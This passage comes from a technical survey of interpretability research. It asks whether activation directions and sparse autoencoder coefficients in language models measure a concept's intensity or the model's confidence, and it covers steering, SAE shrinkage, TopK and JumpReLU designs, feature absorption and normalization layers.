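Gupta and colleagues analysed 32,799 web excerpts ending in a weekday. Activations for the same day had a scatter of 0.65 times the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. When the researchers replaced the final weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven activations, the scatter fell to 0.23, leaving seven clear clusters. The preceding words had mostly shifted the activations for all seven days together. Without the subtraction, a projection onto the direction from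 the circle's centre to one day would therefore also reflect the context, regardless of the model's confidence in that day.

These results change the interpretation of two earlier findings. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the small shifts that Engels and colleagues had taken as a sign of continuous time, but the "very rainy" control and the train experiment make that interpretation unlikely. Wurgaft and colleagues had found that steering along the circle changed behaviour smoothly, but they steered at layer 28, close to the output. On the same prompts, steering at layer 2 changed it in steps.

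Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weekdays may be a special case because they are discrete. A continuous property such as colour could behave differently. They also note that the positions between days depend on the curve they fitted, and that researchers don't yet know whether low sensitivity reliably marks natural activations.

### Stated confidence and abstention

Other studies from 2026 looked for directions that encode a model's confidence in its answers, whatever the subject. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, asked Gemma 3 27B to rate its confidence in trivia answers. The rating depended on the activation at the line break just after the answer, which the model computes before reading the request for a rating. Replacing this activation with one from a low-confidence question lowered the rating, even though the question and answer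 stayed the same. The activation accounted for 38 percent of the variation in ratings, compared with 10 percent for the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so stated confidence reflects more than these probabilities. Probes could also predict confidence from the activation at the next token, but changing that activation had no effect.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) compared two measures of confidence on multiple-choice questions. Verbal confidence was the model's rating on a ten-step scale. Calibrated confidence was the probability the model gave its chosen option, rescaled to match its accuracy on other questions. The activations just before the answer contained much more information about the model's confidence than about whether it was right. Linear probes on these activations predicted verbal confidence with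 an R² of 0.39 and calibrated confidence with an R² of 0.58, while a probe for correctness scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one only 59 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent.

They then allowed the model to abstain and steered it along the difference between high- and low-confidence activations. Without steering, it abstained on 28.2 percent of questions. Steering raised this to 66.5 percent at the strongest push towards low confidence and lowered it to 7.0 percent at the strongest push towards high confidence. Between these two extremes, accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2 percent to 53.7 percent.

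An analysis of intermediate steps attributed 67 percent of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real options, and 26 percent to a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision. The 67 percent figure is partly circular, because the measure of confidence included the probability of abstaining, and the model abstained whenever that option was the most probable. The steering vector may also be partly a direction for abstaining, because Kumaran and colleagues built it from questions where the best answer was either much more probable than abstaining or only slightly more probable.

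Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, avoided part of this problem by recording activations before Gemma 4 31B was told that it could abstain. Given a random pair of answers, one that the model would later keep and one that it would withdraw, probes told them apart 94 percent of the time, compared with only 66 percent for a correct and a wrong answer. Stated confidence also predicted whether the model would abstain better than it predicted correctness. This could happen if the model applied a cut-off to a noisy estimate of its accuracy. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that calibrated confidence could predict, in four models. The rest still predicted abstention (64 percent for the median comparison) but no longer predicted correctness (49 percent). Stated confidence therefore seems to reflect the model's readiness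 to commit to an answer as well as the answer's chance of being right.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, were more successful at decoding the model's accuracy. In Qwen2.5-7B, one linear probe predicted how often the model solved a question over 50 attempts (R² = 0.55), and another predicted its stated confidence (R² = 0.85). The cosine between the two probe directions was below 0.04, but the probes used activations from different prompts, and the angle between the confidence and accuracy directions depends on the prompt. For directions computed as differences of means, the cosine reached 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence and −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem.

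They also steered three models along a direction for stated confidence. A strength of 1 adds a vector as long as an average activation. The table shows the average confidence, in percent, that the models stated on mathematics problems.

| Steering strength | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 23.1 | 18.2 | 29.3 |
| −0.50 | 51.4 | 29.3 | 35.7 |
| −0.25 | 57.2 | 37.4 | 48.6 |
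| 0 | 64.7 | 45.3 | 66.0 |
| 0.25 | 64.7 | 55.1 | 82.1 |
| 0.50 | 88.6 | 71.4 | 84.3 |
| 0.75 | 99.0 | 85.8 | 92.5 |

Miao and Ungar describe the effect as approximately linear. Stated confidence never falls as the strength increases, but equal steps in strength change it by unequal amounts, most obviously in Mistral. A log-odds scale doesn't fit better. For Llama, converting the averages to log-odds gives changes of between 0.3 and 0.9 per step, which are less even than the changes in percent.

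### Separating "probably very hot" from "certainly mild"

Linguists distinguish degree from certainty. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) recounts Lakoff's 1973 argument that membership in a category is a matter of degree, which hedges can adjust, as in "sort of hot". Fraser (2010) noted that hedges also show how committed a speaker is to a statement, as in "probably hot".

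Comparing "probably very hot" with "certainly mild" can't show whether a "hot" direction encodes intensity or confidence. A certainly mild day is certainly not hot, so both readings put "probably very hot" further along. Both days have to count as hot, as in "possibly scorching" and "definitely hot, but only just", and a full test needs every combination of degree and certainty. Suppose "slightly hot" means 30 degrees, "very hot" means 40, "probably" means a 70 percent chance, and a day that doesn't turn out hot is a mild 20 degrees.

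| Phrase | Degree if true | Probability of "hot" | Average temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| certainly slightly hot | 30 | 100% | 30 |
| probably slightly hot | 30 | 70% | 27 |
| certainly very hot | 40 | 100% | 40 |
| probably very hot | 40 | 70% | 34 |

"Probably very hot" should lie further along the direction than "certainly slightly hot" if distance encodes intensity, and less far if it encodes confidence. By combining "probably" and "certainly" with both "very hot" and "slightly hot", researchers could also test whether the model combines degree and certainty into an expected temperature. If it does, changing "certainly" to "probably" should reduce the projection more for the very hot day than for the slightly hot one (by 6 degrees instead of 3).

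The projection could also respond to the word "probably" itself. As a control, researchers could attach "probably" to another claim, as in "It was probably Tuesday, and the day was very hot". This should leave the projection unchanged if the model applies the doubt to the right claim. They could then move activations along the direction and ask the model how hot the day was and how sure it is.

No study appears to have crossed certainty with degree in this way. Gupta and colleagues varied certainty about weekdays, which don't come in degrees, and the work on adjective scales varied degree without varying certainty.

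## What weak and strong sparse autoencoder activations mean

A researcher studying a "hot weather" direction can write sentences that vary in degree or certainty, but the directions in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) come without a concept attached. Researchers have to work out what each one stands for and what its coefficient measures. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which proposes a method for finding patterns in collections of text, ignores the size of coefficients by default because researchers don't yet understand well what the size means.

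*ConceptScope* (2025), an SAE study of images, treats the coefficients as confidence scores for the presence of a concept, but also reports that they track the concept's degree. The coefficients had a correlation of 0.71 with the similarity between an image and a class name, as computed by CLIP, a model that matches images to text. This similarity could rise with either degree or confidence, so the correlation doesn't show which of them the coefficients track.

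### From activation to coefficient

In the design of Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, the SAE's encoder computes the coefficient of feature i for an activation x as

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·(x − b) + cᵢ),

where b is a constant vector. The coefficient is therefore a projection onto the encoder's vector wᵢ, shifted by a constant cᵢ and cut off at zero. Training also penalises large coefficients, which causes shrinkage.

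Many newer SAEs have a separate threshold for each feature. They set scores below it to zero and leave higher scores unchanged, so even the weakest non-zero coefficient can be large. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, compared active features with their thresholds at layer 31 of Gemma-3-27B, where about 22 of 16,384 features were active per text. The median active feature was at 1.67 times its threshold, and only 11.6 percent of active features were within 10 percent of their thresholds.

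The features' activation thresholds ranged from 201 to 5,198. A coefficient of 1,000 would be about five times the lowest threshold but far too small to activate the feature with the highest threshold. A coefficient is therefore weak or strong only relative to the same feature's other coefficients.

### Arabic script and DNA

A feature is specific to a concept if the concept is usually present when the feature is active. Bricken and colleagues measured specificity at different coefficient sizes in a one-layer transformer, using an SAE with 4,096 features. They chose concepts that a simple formula can detect, such as Arabic script, and scored each piece of text s by

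log(P(s | Arabic script) / P(s)),

which is positive when the text is more probable in Arabic script than in the dataset as a whole.

Only 0.13 percent of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but they made up 81 percent of the tokens that activated the Arabic feature. The share was 25 percent when the feature was barely active and 98 percent when its coefficient was above 5. Because Arabic script is so rare, even barely active values multiply the odds that a token is in Arabic script by about 250, though most such tokens are not. A coefficient above 5 multiplies the odds by about 38,000.

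A token either is or isn't in Arabic script, so the rise from 25 to 98 percent can't reflect a rising degree of the concept. It fits the confidence reading better, but only in the sense that a larger coefficient can make a researcher more confident that the token is in Arabic script. The model itself may not represent any uncertainty about these tokens.

Bricken and colleagues suggest that weak activations could be inconsistent because a learned direction is at a slight angle to the ideal one. Suppose the encoder's vector has a cosine of 0.95 with the true direction for Arabic and 0.2 with the one for Hebrew. Ignoring the constants, an Arabic token with an amount of 10 gets a coefficient of 9.5, and one with an amount of 2 gets 1.9. A Hebrew token with an amount of 10 gets 2. A coefficient of about 2 can therefore mean a little Arabic or a lot of Hebrew. Their Hebrew feature did respond weakly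 to other non-Latin scripts.

Weak activations can also look less specific than they are because the test for the concept is too strict. The formula used to identify DNA treated it as random strings of the letters A, T, C and G. All ten randomly chosen examples with an activation above 6 were DNA. At lower activations, the feature and the formula often disagreed, and in all but two of these cases the feature was responding to real DNA that the formula missed, for example because the sequence contained spaces.

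Weak false alarms affect the model's output less than strong ones. In a one-layer model, a feature's effect on the scores for the next token is proportional to its coefficient, apart from rescaling by the normalization layer. Most of the Arabic feature's activation, summed over all tokens, came from Arabic text. Bricken and colleagues give only a looser argument that larger coefficients also have larger effects in deeper models.

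### When a feature stays silent

Sensitivity, the reverse of specificity, is how often a feature is active when its concept is present. The Arabic feature was inactive on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, but another Arabic feature was active there.

In July 2024, researchers at Anthropic tested sensitivity for concepts too vague to define with a formula. They used features from an SAE trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, including ones they had labelled brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens and rated each concept's relevance to each snippet from 0 to 10, based on how often the snippet mentioned the concept and how central it was. The researchers then checked whether the feature was active anywhere in the snippet.

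The brain sciences feature was not active in most of the snippets that Claude rated 9 or 10 for neuroscience. For example, Claude gave a 10 to a passage about proteins that stop nerve fibres from growing back after an injury, but the feature was zero on every token. Other features represented some of the missing content, including one that was active very close to the word "brain". For tourist attractions, a different feature, which responded to descriptions of their history, was active in every snippet rated 9 or higher. But the researchers could not account for all clear instances of a concept by combining features they could interpret.

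This makes it hard to read a single coefficient as either intensity or confidence. The passage about nerve fibres is clearly and centrally about neuroscience, so the coefficient should be high on either reading. The ratings apply to whole snippets and the coefficients to single tokens, so they needn't match closely, but that difference doesn't explain why the coefficient is zero on every token.

### Different meanings at different strengths

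In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) examined whether a feature's meaning changes with the strength of its activation. They trained SAEs on SmolLM2, a 135-million-parameter model, and sorted each feature's activating examples into ten equal groups by strength. In their first test, a judge saw four examples from one group and one text that did not activate the feature, and had to find the odd one out. The researchers themselves were the human judges. They were right 65 percent of the time on average and 78 percent of the time for the strongest examples, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Language models acting as judges also did worse on weak examples, but still better than chance.

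In the second test, all five examples activated the feature, but one came from a different strength group. If a feature has a single meaning and is either on or off, the judge should do no better than guessing at picking it out. If the feature measures a degree, the task should get easier as the groups get further apart, and it shouldn't matter whether the odd one out is stronger or weaker than the others.

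The results fit neither prediction. When Llama 3.1 70B had to find one example from the weakest group among four from the strongest, it succeeded 51 percent of the time. When it had to find a strong example among weak ones, its accuracy was never above chance and fell to about 13 percent. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of these features can't be both binary and limited to one meaning, but they also see no clear evidence of features that measure degree. One explanation for the difference in accuracy is that weak examples have little in common. A clear, strong example among them would then look like the most typical of the five, and the model would pick one of the others. In that case, weak examples would contain a mixture of content rather than milder versions of what appears in strong examples.

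In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim about neurons, meaning single entries of the activation vector. They found that a neuron's values for each topic form a bell curve, and that the curves for different topics have different centres. For one neuron in Llama-3.2-3B, news stories near the centre of the science and technology curve were about microprocessors. Stories near the upper end mixed technology with business, such as subscription plans for wireless internet, and those near the lower end included one about gene-altered marathon runners.

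None of the four readings (presence, confidence, intensity or quantity) describes such a neuron, because its topics have no natural order. The bracket feature in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* is different because its three values represent increasing depths of nesting. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) treats an SAE feature that encodes several concepts by activation size as a failure to separate them, and its scoring method penalises such features.

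To test whether the ranges matter, Haider and colleagues tried to erase one topic at a time by setting selected neurons to zero, either always or only when their values fell within 2.5 standard deviations of the topic's average. On news stories in Llama, both methods lowered accuracy on the target topic by about 93 percentage points. Accuracy on the other topics fell by 66 points when the neurons were always set to zero and by 48 when they were set to zero only within the range. They report a similar advantage for the range-limited method with SAE features.

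Some of this advantage comes simply from the second method changing fewer values. The remaining damage is also hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the curves overlap little. If few values from other topics fell within the erased range, those topics should not have lost 48 points. The centres of the curves may well differ, but a single value is often not enough to identify the topic.

### Inserting a few tokens

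Strong activations also pose a problem. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether strong activations of "reasoning features" reflect reasoning. Other studies had found such features by comparing step-by-step solutions with ordinary text. But the solutions also differ in wording, because they contain many phrases such as "let me" and "wait".

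Ma and colleagues selected the 100 features that best separated the two kinds of text, scoring each text by the feature's highest coefficient in it. For each feature, they found the tokens that activated it most, then inserted a few of them into 64-token passages of ordinary text. In the simplest versions of the test, they added three tokens at the start, scattered them through the passage or replaced existing words with them. In other versions, they inserted sequences of two or three tokens. The inserted tokens added no reasoning, so a feature that detects reasoning should hardly respond.

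Across 14 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45 and 90 percent of the features responded to inserted tokens. These figures include small effects, and Ma and colleagues counted only the most effective of eight ways of inserting tokens for each feature, which makes a positive result more likely. Between 23 and 66 percent of the features showed a large effect, of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

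For layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, they also reported the size of the coefficients:

| Text | Mean | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 416.5 | 26.2 | 1,366.8 |
| Ordinary, with inserted tokens | 549.8 | 68.5 | 1,971.5 |
| Reasoning | 558.3 | 144.2 | 2,010.3 |

Inserting the tokens closed 94 percent of the gap in mean activation between ordinary text and reasoning text, and about the same share of the gap at the 90th percentile, but only 36 percent of the gap in the median. A few tokens can therefore reproduce the strong activations seen on reasoning text, but typical activations still differ.

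Ma and colleagues also examined 248 features that had not responded to inserted tokens. They had the language model Gemini 3 Pro write ordinary texts that would activate each feature and reword reasoning texts so that they no longer activated it. One feature responded strongly to stories about stocking a break room or filtering a water supply, as long as they were full of words such as "effectively", "comprehensively" and "thoroughly". It barely responded to a plainly worded solution to a subtraction problem about stickers. A very high value of this feature reflects an accumulation of surface cues, so anyone using it to measure reasoning would rank the break-room story above the subtraction solution.

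None of the 248 features passed. The rewording test was strict, though, because some of the new versions summarised the reasoning instead of repeating its steps, and a feature that does track reasoning might respond less to a summary. The results also don't rule out that the model represents reasoning across many features.

The paper gives a mathematical reason why SAEs may favour cues. In a simplified SAE with perpendicular directions, the penalty on coefficients subtracts a fixed amount from each one and sets those smaller than that amount to zero. Suppose the penalty subtracts 1. A cue with length 3 along one direction keeps a coefficient of 2. If the rest of the reasoning is spread over 100 directions with length 0.3 along each, its total length is also √(100 × 0.3²) = 3, but all its coefficients become zero.

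### Labels written from the strongest examples

Labels for SAE features usually come from the texts that activate them most. For the Arabic feature, those texts would all be in Arabic script, so the label would be correct for strong activations and wrong for most of the weakest ones. For the reasoning features, the strongest examples in a set of worked solutions would all contain reasoning, whichever words the feature responded to.

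*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) shows that examining only the strongest activations in image models can miss many neurons with unrelated meanings. An earlier study that did this found unrelated meanings in 31 percent of neurons. The 2023 study inspected 128 neurons across their whole activation range and found unrelated meanings in about 85 percent.

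To sample across a feature's whole range, Bricken and colleagues divided the activations from zero to the feature's maximum into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from each. One of them then scored how well each interval's examples fitted a single explanation, without knowing whether they came from an SAE feature or a neuron. Stronger activations fitted better. They also had a language model predict activation strengths from a feature's label, with half of the test examples drawn from across the range. An earlier version of this test used only the strongest examples and random ones. Since most features are inactive on most text, it mainly checked whether a label could be used to tell strong activations from zero.

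Sampling across the range can't reveal texts that contain the concept but leave the feature at zero. Finding those texts requires selecting them by content, as Anthropic did with Claude's ratings. Karne used translations to test features whose labels described content and which were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version. At layer 53 of Gemma-3-27B, these features failed to activate on 7 percent of English rewordings, 26 percent of Serbian translations in Latin script and 35 percent of the same translations in Cyrillic. The two Serbian versions differ only in script, and nothing in the labels indicates that script matters.

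Karne counted features only as active or inactive, so some of these misses may be smaller changes than they appear. A feature at 1.67 times its threshold drops to zero if its score falls by only about 40 percent.

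## How sparse autoencoder training distorts activation size

Later SAE designs added a separate threshold for each feature. Earlier designs, including the one with the Arabic feature, penalized the sum of the coefficients, which causes shrinkage.

### What the penalty subtracts

Suppose an activation contains a single feature with true strength x, and the SAE has already learned its direction, a vector of length one. If the SAE gives the feature a coefficient of a, the reconstruction misses by x − a. Training then minimises

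(x − a)² + λa,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty, known as an L1 penalty. The slope of this expression is −2(x − a) + λ, which is zero at a = x − λ/2. If x is less than λ/2, the best coefficient is zero, because coefficients can't be negative. With λ = 1, the results are:

| True strength | Coefficient | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 100% |

The sparsity penalty subtracts the same amount from every strength above the cut-off, which preserves the differences between strengths but changes their ratios. If it subtracts 0.5, strengths of 5 and 1 become coefficients of 4.5 and 0.5. The difference is still 4, but the ratio rises from 5 to 9.

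Robert Tibshirani described this effect in 1996 for the lasso, a form of regression with the same penalty. Wright and Sharkey identified it in SAEs (*Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, 2024), and other researchers now usually call it shrinkage. Wright and Sharkey's loss divides the squared error by d, the number of entries in the activation, so the penalty subtracts λd/2 from each active feature. This is about 0.5 for the SAEs they trained on Pythia-70M, with λ = 0.002 and d = 512.

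On average, the reconstructed activations in the first five of the model's six layers had 84 to 89 percent of the original norm. Shrinkage accounts for only part of this reduction. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) explains that even an unbiased reconstruction is shorter than the original if it leaves anything out. For example, a reconstruction that captures 81 percent of the squared norm has about 90 percent of the norm.

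They therefore use a different measure, γ, which is the number that all the reconstructions must be divided by to minimise the squared error. It is 1 when there is no bias and less than 1 when there is shrinkage. For ordinary SAEs, γ was below 1 and fell further as the penalty increased.

### Features that overlap

The amount subtracted is no longer constant when several active features have overlapping directions. If two active features have a cosine of ρ, the best coefficients are each too small by

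λ / (2(1 + ρ)).

With λ = 1, a feature of strength 5 gets a coefficient of 4.5 beside a perpendicular feature, 4.69 beside one with a cosine of 0.6, and 3.75 beside one with a cosine of −0.6. When the directions are similar, the parts missing from the two coefficients add up to a larger error, so the coefficients shrink less. When the directions partly oppose each other, the missing parts partly cancel, so the coefficients shrink more. The same strength can therefore have different coefficients in different texts, and even the differences between coefficients don't reliably measure differences in strength.

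This calculation assumes that the SAE finds the best coefficients for every activation. In practice, its encoder only multiplies the activation by fixed weights and applies a cut-off. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that such an encoder can't recover every combination of two or more features exactly, even where a slower search could, and this limit doesn't depend on the penalty.

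In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give an example of an SAE without any penalty. Three features have strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the second and third point in opposite directions. The SAE's coefficients are 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature appears weaker than the first. In their analysis, an SAE recovers all the strengths only when features are so rare that two are almost never active together.

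Whether this example shows a measurement error is debatable. The activation contains only the difference, 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2, so a later layer that reads along this direction also gets 0.2. The coefficient may accurately measure what the rest of the model can use, even though it misstates the strengths that went into the activation.

### Correcting the sizes after training

Wright and Sharkey tried to repair SAEs they had already trained. They gave each feature its own multiplier and continued training without the sparsity penalty, adjusting only the multipliers and the decoder. They froze the encoder because adjusting it too made far more features active. This fine-tuning reduced the squared error by 9 percent. Substituting reconstructions for the real activations raises Pythia's perplexity, and fine-tuning removed 24 percent of that increase.

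A multiplier can't fully undo a subtraction. If strengths of 5 and 1 are equally common, the best single multiplier for their coefficients of 4.5 and 0.5 is 1.12, which gives 5.05 and 0.56. The feature of strength 0.4 stays at zero. Wright and Sharkey also expected the correction not to depend on how often a feature is active, but features that were active more often needed larger multipliers (a correlation of 0.79). The one-feature formula therefore doesn't fully describe a real SAE.

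### Gated SAEs

In an ordinary SAE, one number determines both whether a feature is active and how large its coefficient is. The gated design of Rajamanoharan and colleagues uses two. For an activation h, it computes

g = w·(h − b) + c₁

m = max(0, r·w·(h − b) + c₂),

and the coefficient is m if g is positive and zero otherwise. Both numbers use the same encoder vector w, but each has its own constant, and r rescales the second. The L1 penalty applies only to the positive values of g, so making m smaller no longer reduces the penalty. Because g would otherwise have no reason to track the feature, training also requires the positive values of g to reconstruct the activation through a frozen copy of the decoder.

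This brought γ close to 1 in a one-layer model and in Pythia-2.8B. But γ is a single number for the whole SAE, so it can equal 1 even when some coefficients are too large and others too small. The penalty also still affects which weak features count as active.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues then tested how much of the gated design's improvement in reconstruction came from correcting the sizes. They froze an ordinary SAE and trained only new values of r and c₂. This removed the average bias but produced only a small part of the improvement. Most of the rest apparently came from better directions, so the L1 penalty distorts the directions as well as the sizes of their coefficients.

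### JumpReLU and lower powers

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes another way an ordinary SAE can underestimate feature strengths. The encoder's score for a feature is high when the feature is present, but it is sometimes also positive when the feature is absent, which produces a false activation. An ordinary SAE can remove these false activations by lowering the constant term in the score, but this also lowers every correct coefficient.

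JumpReLU, the design with a separate threshold θ for each feature, avoids this:

coefficient = s if s > θ, and 0 otherwise,

where s is the score. Training penalises the number of active features, whatever their size. For a single feature, an exact coefficient then costs λ and a coefficient of zero costs x², so the SAE should keep the feature if x is greater than √λ. With λ = 0.25, strengths of 5, 1 and 0.4 become 5, 1 and 0.

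Weak activations are still measured inaccurately. Suppose a feature's true strength is 0.4, but leakage from other features changes its score to 0.2 in half of the texts and 0.6 in the other half. With a threshold of 0.5, the coefficient is 0 in the first half and 0.6 in the second, so anyone who looks only at the active examples will overestimate the strength.

Another option is to change the penalty from λa to λaᵖ and gradually lower p during training. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) lowered p from 1 to 0.2 while training SAEs on chess and Othello models. At p = 0.2 and λ = 1, a strength of 5 would lose only about 0.03 and a strength of 1 about 0.11, so weak features still shrink more. The method performed about as well as gated SAEs.

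### TopK

The TopK design, which keeps only the k highest scores, has no penalty at all:

coefficients = TopK(W(h − b)),

where W contains the encoder vectors of all the features. Training minimises only the squared error. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used this design to train an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4.

In a TopK autoencoder, which keeps only the k largest coefficients, a feature's coefficient depends on the strength of the other features. With k = 2, perpendicular features with strengths of 5, 1 and 0.4 get coefficients of 5, 1 and 0. If the text also contains a perpendicular feature of strength 3, the coefficient of 1 drops to 0, even though that feature's strength is the same. The BatchTopK variant fixes only the average number of active features, so a complicated text can have more of them than a simple one,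 but the cut-off still depends on the other features in the batch.

### Refitting the sizes

Gao and colleagues also introduced a direct test for shrinkage in SAEs, adapting a procedure statisticians already used with the lasso. They ran the encoder to find the active features, kept those features and their directions fixed, and searched for the non-negative coefficients that best reconstructed each activation. If training had made the coefficients too small, refitting should increase them.

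Refitting increased the coefficients on average in SAEs with an L1 penalty, but not in TopK SAEs. It improved the reconstructions of both, but closed only part of the gap between the two designs. Correcting the sizes was also not enough in the gated experiment.

The audit *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, July 2026) repeated the test on SAEs trained on a toy model that compresses 32 artificial features into 8 dimensions. Bal chose one SAE of each type, each with about four active features per activation, and refitted the coefficients for 5,000 new activations.

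| | L1 penalty | TopK |
|---|---|---|
| Active features per activation | 4.23 | 4.00 |
| Reduction in squared error | 91.2% | 64.8% |
| Average change in active coefficients | +22.5% | −0.05% |

The L1 result is strong evidence of shrinkage, since raising the coefficients by nearly a quarter removed 91 percent of the error. Refitting the TopK coefficients did not change their average, but it still removed almost two-thirds of the error. Many individual coefficients must therefore have been wrong, some too high and others too low. The exact percentages apply only to this toy model.

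Refitting also can't restore a feature that the SAE left out, and it may inflate the coefficients of the others. Suppose the activation contains two features with strengths 5 and 0.4, the cosine between their directions is 0.6, and the SAE selects only the first. The refitted coefficient is 5 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 5.24, which gives the best reconstruction but is larger than the feature's true strength.

### Accurate reconstruction and the strength of a concept

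*Thinking vs. NoThinking* (an SAE study from 2026) argues that TopK lets the SAE learn "precise feature strengths" because no penalty pushes the coefficients down. The refitting tests support one part of this argument, that the coefficients reconstruct the activation without a downward bias. But an accurate reconstruction doesn't establish the other part, that each coefficient measures how strongly its concept is present, because many different sets of features and coefficients can add up to the same activation.

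In Bal's toy model, the TopK SAE with k = 4 had a direction closely matching each of the 22 features that the toy model represented well. For two of these features, however, the matching coefficient was zero every time the feature appeared alone. Each pointed in the opposite direction to another feature, and the SAE had learned one direction for the pair. Since coefficients can't be negative, only the other feature could activate it. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explores whether a single SAE feature could represent both opposites.

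An SAE can also split a concept across several features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of punctuation, which may become separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, with no feature for punctuation in general. In that case, no single coefficient measures the amount of punctuation.

Absorption is harder to notice because the general feature remains but fails to activate in some cases where a more specific feature activates instead. In an example from *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a feature for words that start with L is inactive on "lion" because the "lion" feature also encodes the first letter.

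Sparse training rewards merging a general feature into a more specific one. Suppose the model represents "starts with L" and "lion" along perpendicular directions, each with a strength of 1. Two separate SAE features would need coefficients of 1 and 1, while a single feature pointing halfway between them needs a coefficient of only √2 (about 1.41). This reduces the L1 penalty and the number of active features, which frees one of the k places in a TopK SAE. But the coefficient for "starts with L" is now 0 on "lion" and 1 on a word without its own feature, such as "ladle", although both words start with L.

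The general feature may also lose only part of its strength. *C²R* (2026) describes this with a number α that measures how much a second feature shares the general feature's concept. At α = 0 the general feature carries the whole concept, and at intermediate values both features carry part of it.

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by requiring the first few features to reconstruct the activation without help from the more specific ones. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that this lowered an absorption score for first letters in Gemma-2-2B from 0.49 to 0.05. However, *Feature Hedging* (2025) found that these small groups of features are more prone to mixing correlated concepts. For example, if "hot" and "sunny" often occur together, a "hot" feature may also respond to sunshine.

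The number of features that share a direction also depends on the training objective. In one experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, an ordinary SAE had 593 features clustered around a single high-variance direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's predictions and later activations had only two. Removing that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output, so the 593 features reflected how much the activations varied along it more than how much the model used it.

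Adding up the coefficients of related features doesn't give a concept's total strength, because the features' directions differ. The sum has to weight each coefficient by the dot product of its feature's direction with the concept's direction. For "lion", the dot product with "starts with L" is 0.71, so the coefficient of 1.41 gives the correct strength of 1.41 × 0.71, or 1. But this requires already knowing the concept's direction, and the weighted sum over all features equals the projection of the reconstructed activation onto that direction, apart from a constant. A researcher who has the direction could project the original activation instead and avoid the SAE's reconstruction error.

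## What normalization layers do to vector length

In most language models, a normalization layer rescales the activation before it enters the next block, so even an exact projection of the original activation doesn't give the value that the block uses. A long activation and a short one that point the same way become the same input to the block. Length still affects the output, because the residual stream keeps the activation at its original length.

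### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

The two common kinds of normalization layer are LayerNorm and RMSNorm. For an activation x with d entries, they compute

LayerNorm(x) = g ⊙ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + b

RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / √(m + ε).

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the entries of x, m is the mean of the squared entries, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Training sets the vectors g and b, which are the same for every activation. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero.

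For the activation (3, 4), the mean of the squares is 12.5, and its square root is 3.54. If g is 1 everywhere, RMSNorm gives (0.85, 1.13). For (6, 8), the root mean square is 7.07, and the output is again (0.85, 1.13). Both RMSNorm and LayerNorm cancel any positive multiplier in this way, unless the activation is so short that ε matters.

Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024) explain in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* that LayerNorm and RMSNorm both output a vector of norm √d before g and b are applied. LayerNorm also removes the part of the activation along the vector (1, 1, …, 1), but that part is small. In six of the seven models they tested, activations were on average within about 1.3 degrees of perpendicular to that vector. In GPT-2 XL the average angle was 101 degrees, so removing that part shortens the activation by only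 about 2 percent.

After RMSNorm, the projection onto a direction is therefore √d times the cosine. Suppose a model's activations have 4,096 entries, and the activations for two texts both have a projection of 10 onto the "hot weather" direction but have norms of 20 and 40. The cosines are 0.5 and 0.25, so the projections after RMSNorm are 32 and 16. The second text may describe an equally hot day, with an activation that just has larger components in other directions. The learned vector g doesn't change this, because it can be merged into the next layer's weights, as Ferrando and colleagues explain.

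A model therefore has to pass intensity to the next block by lengthening only the part of the activation along the heat direction, which changes the activation's angle, rather than by lengthening the whole activation.

### Why length still matters

In most current models, a block's output is added to the activation as it was before normalization:

new x = x + F(Norm(x)),

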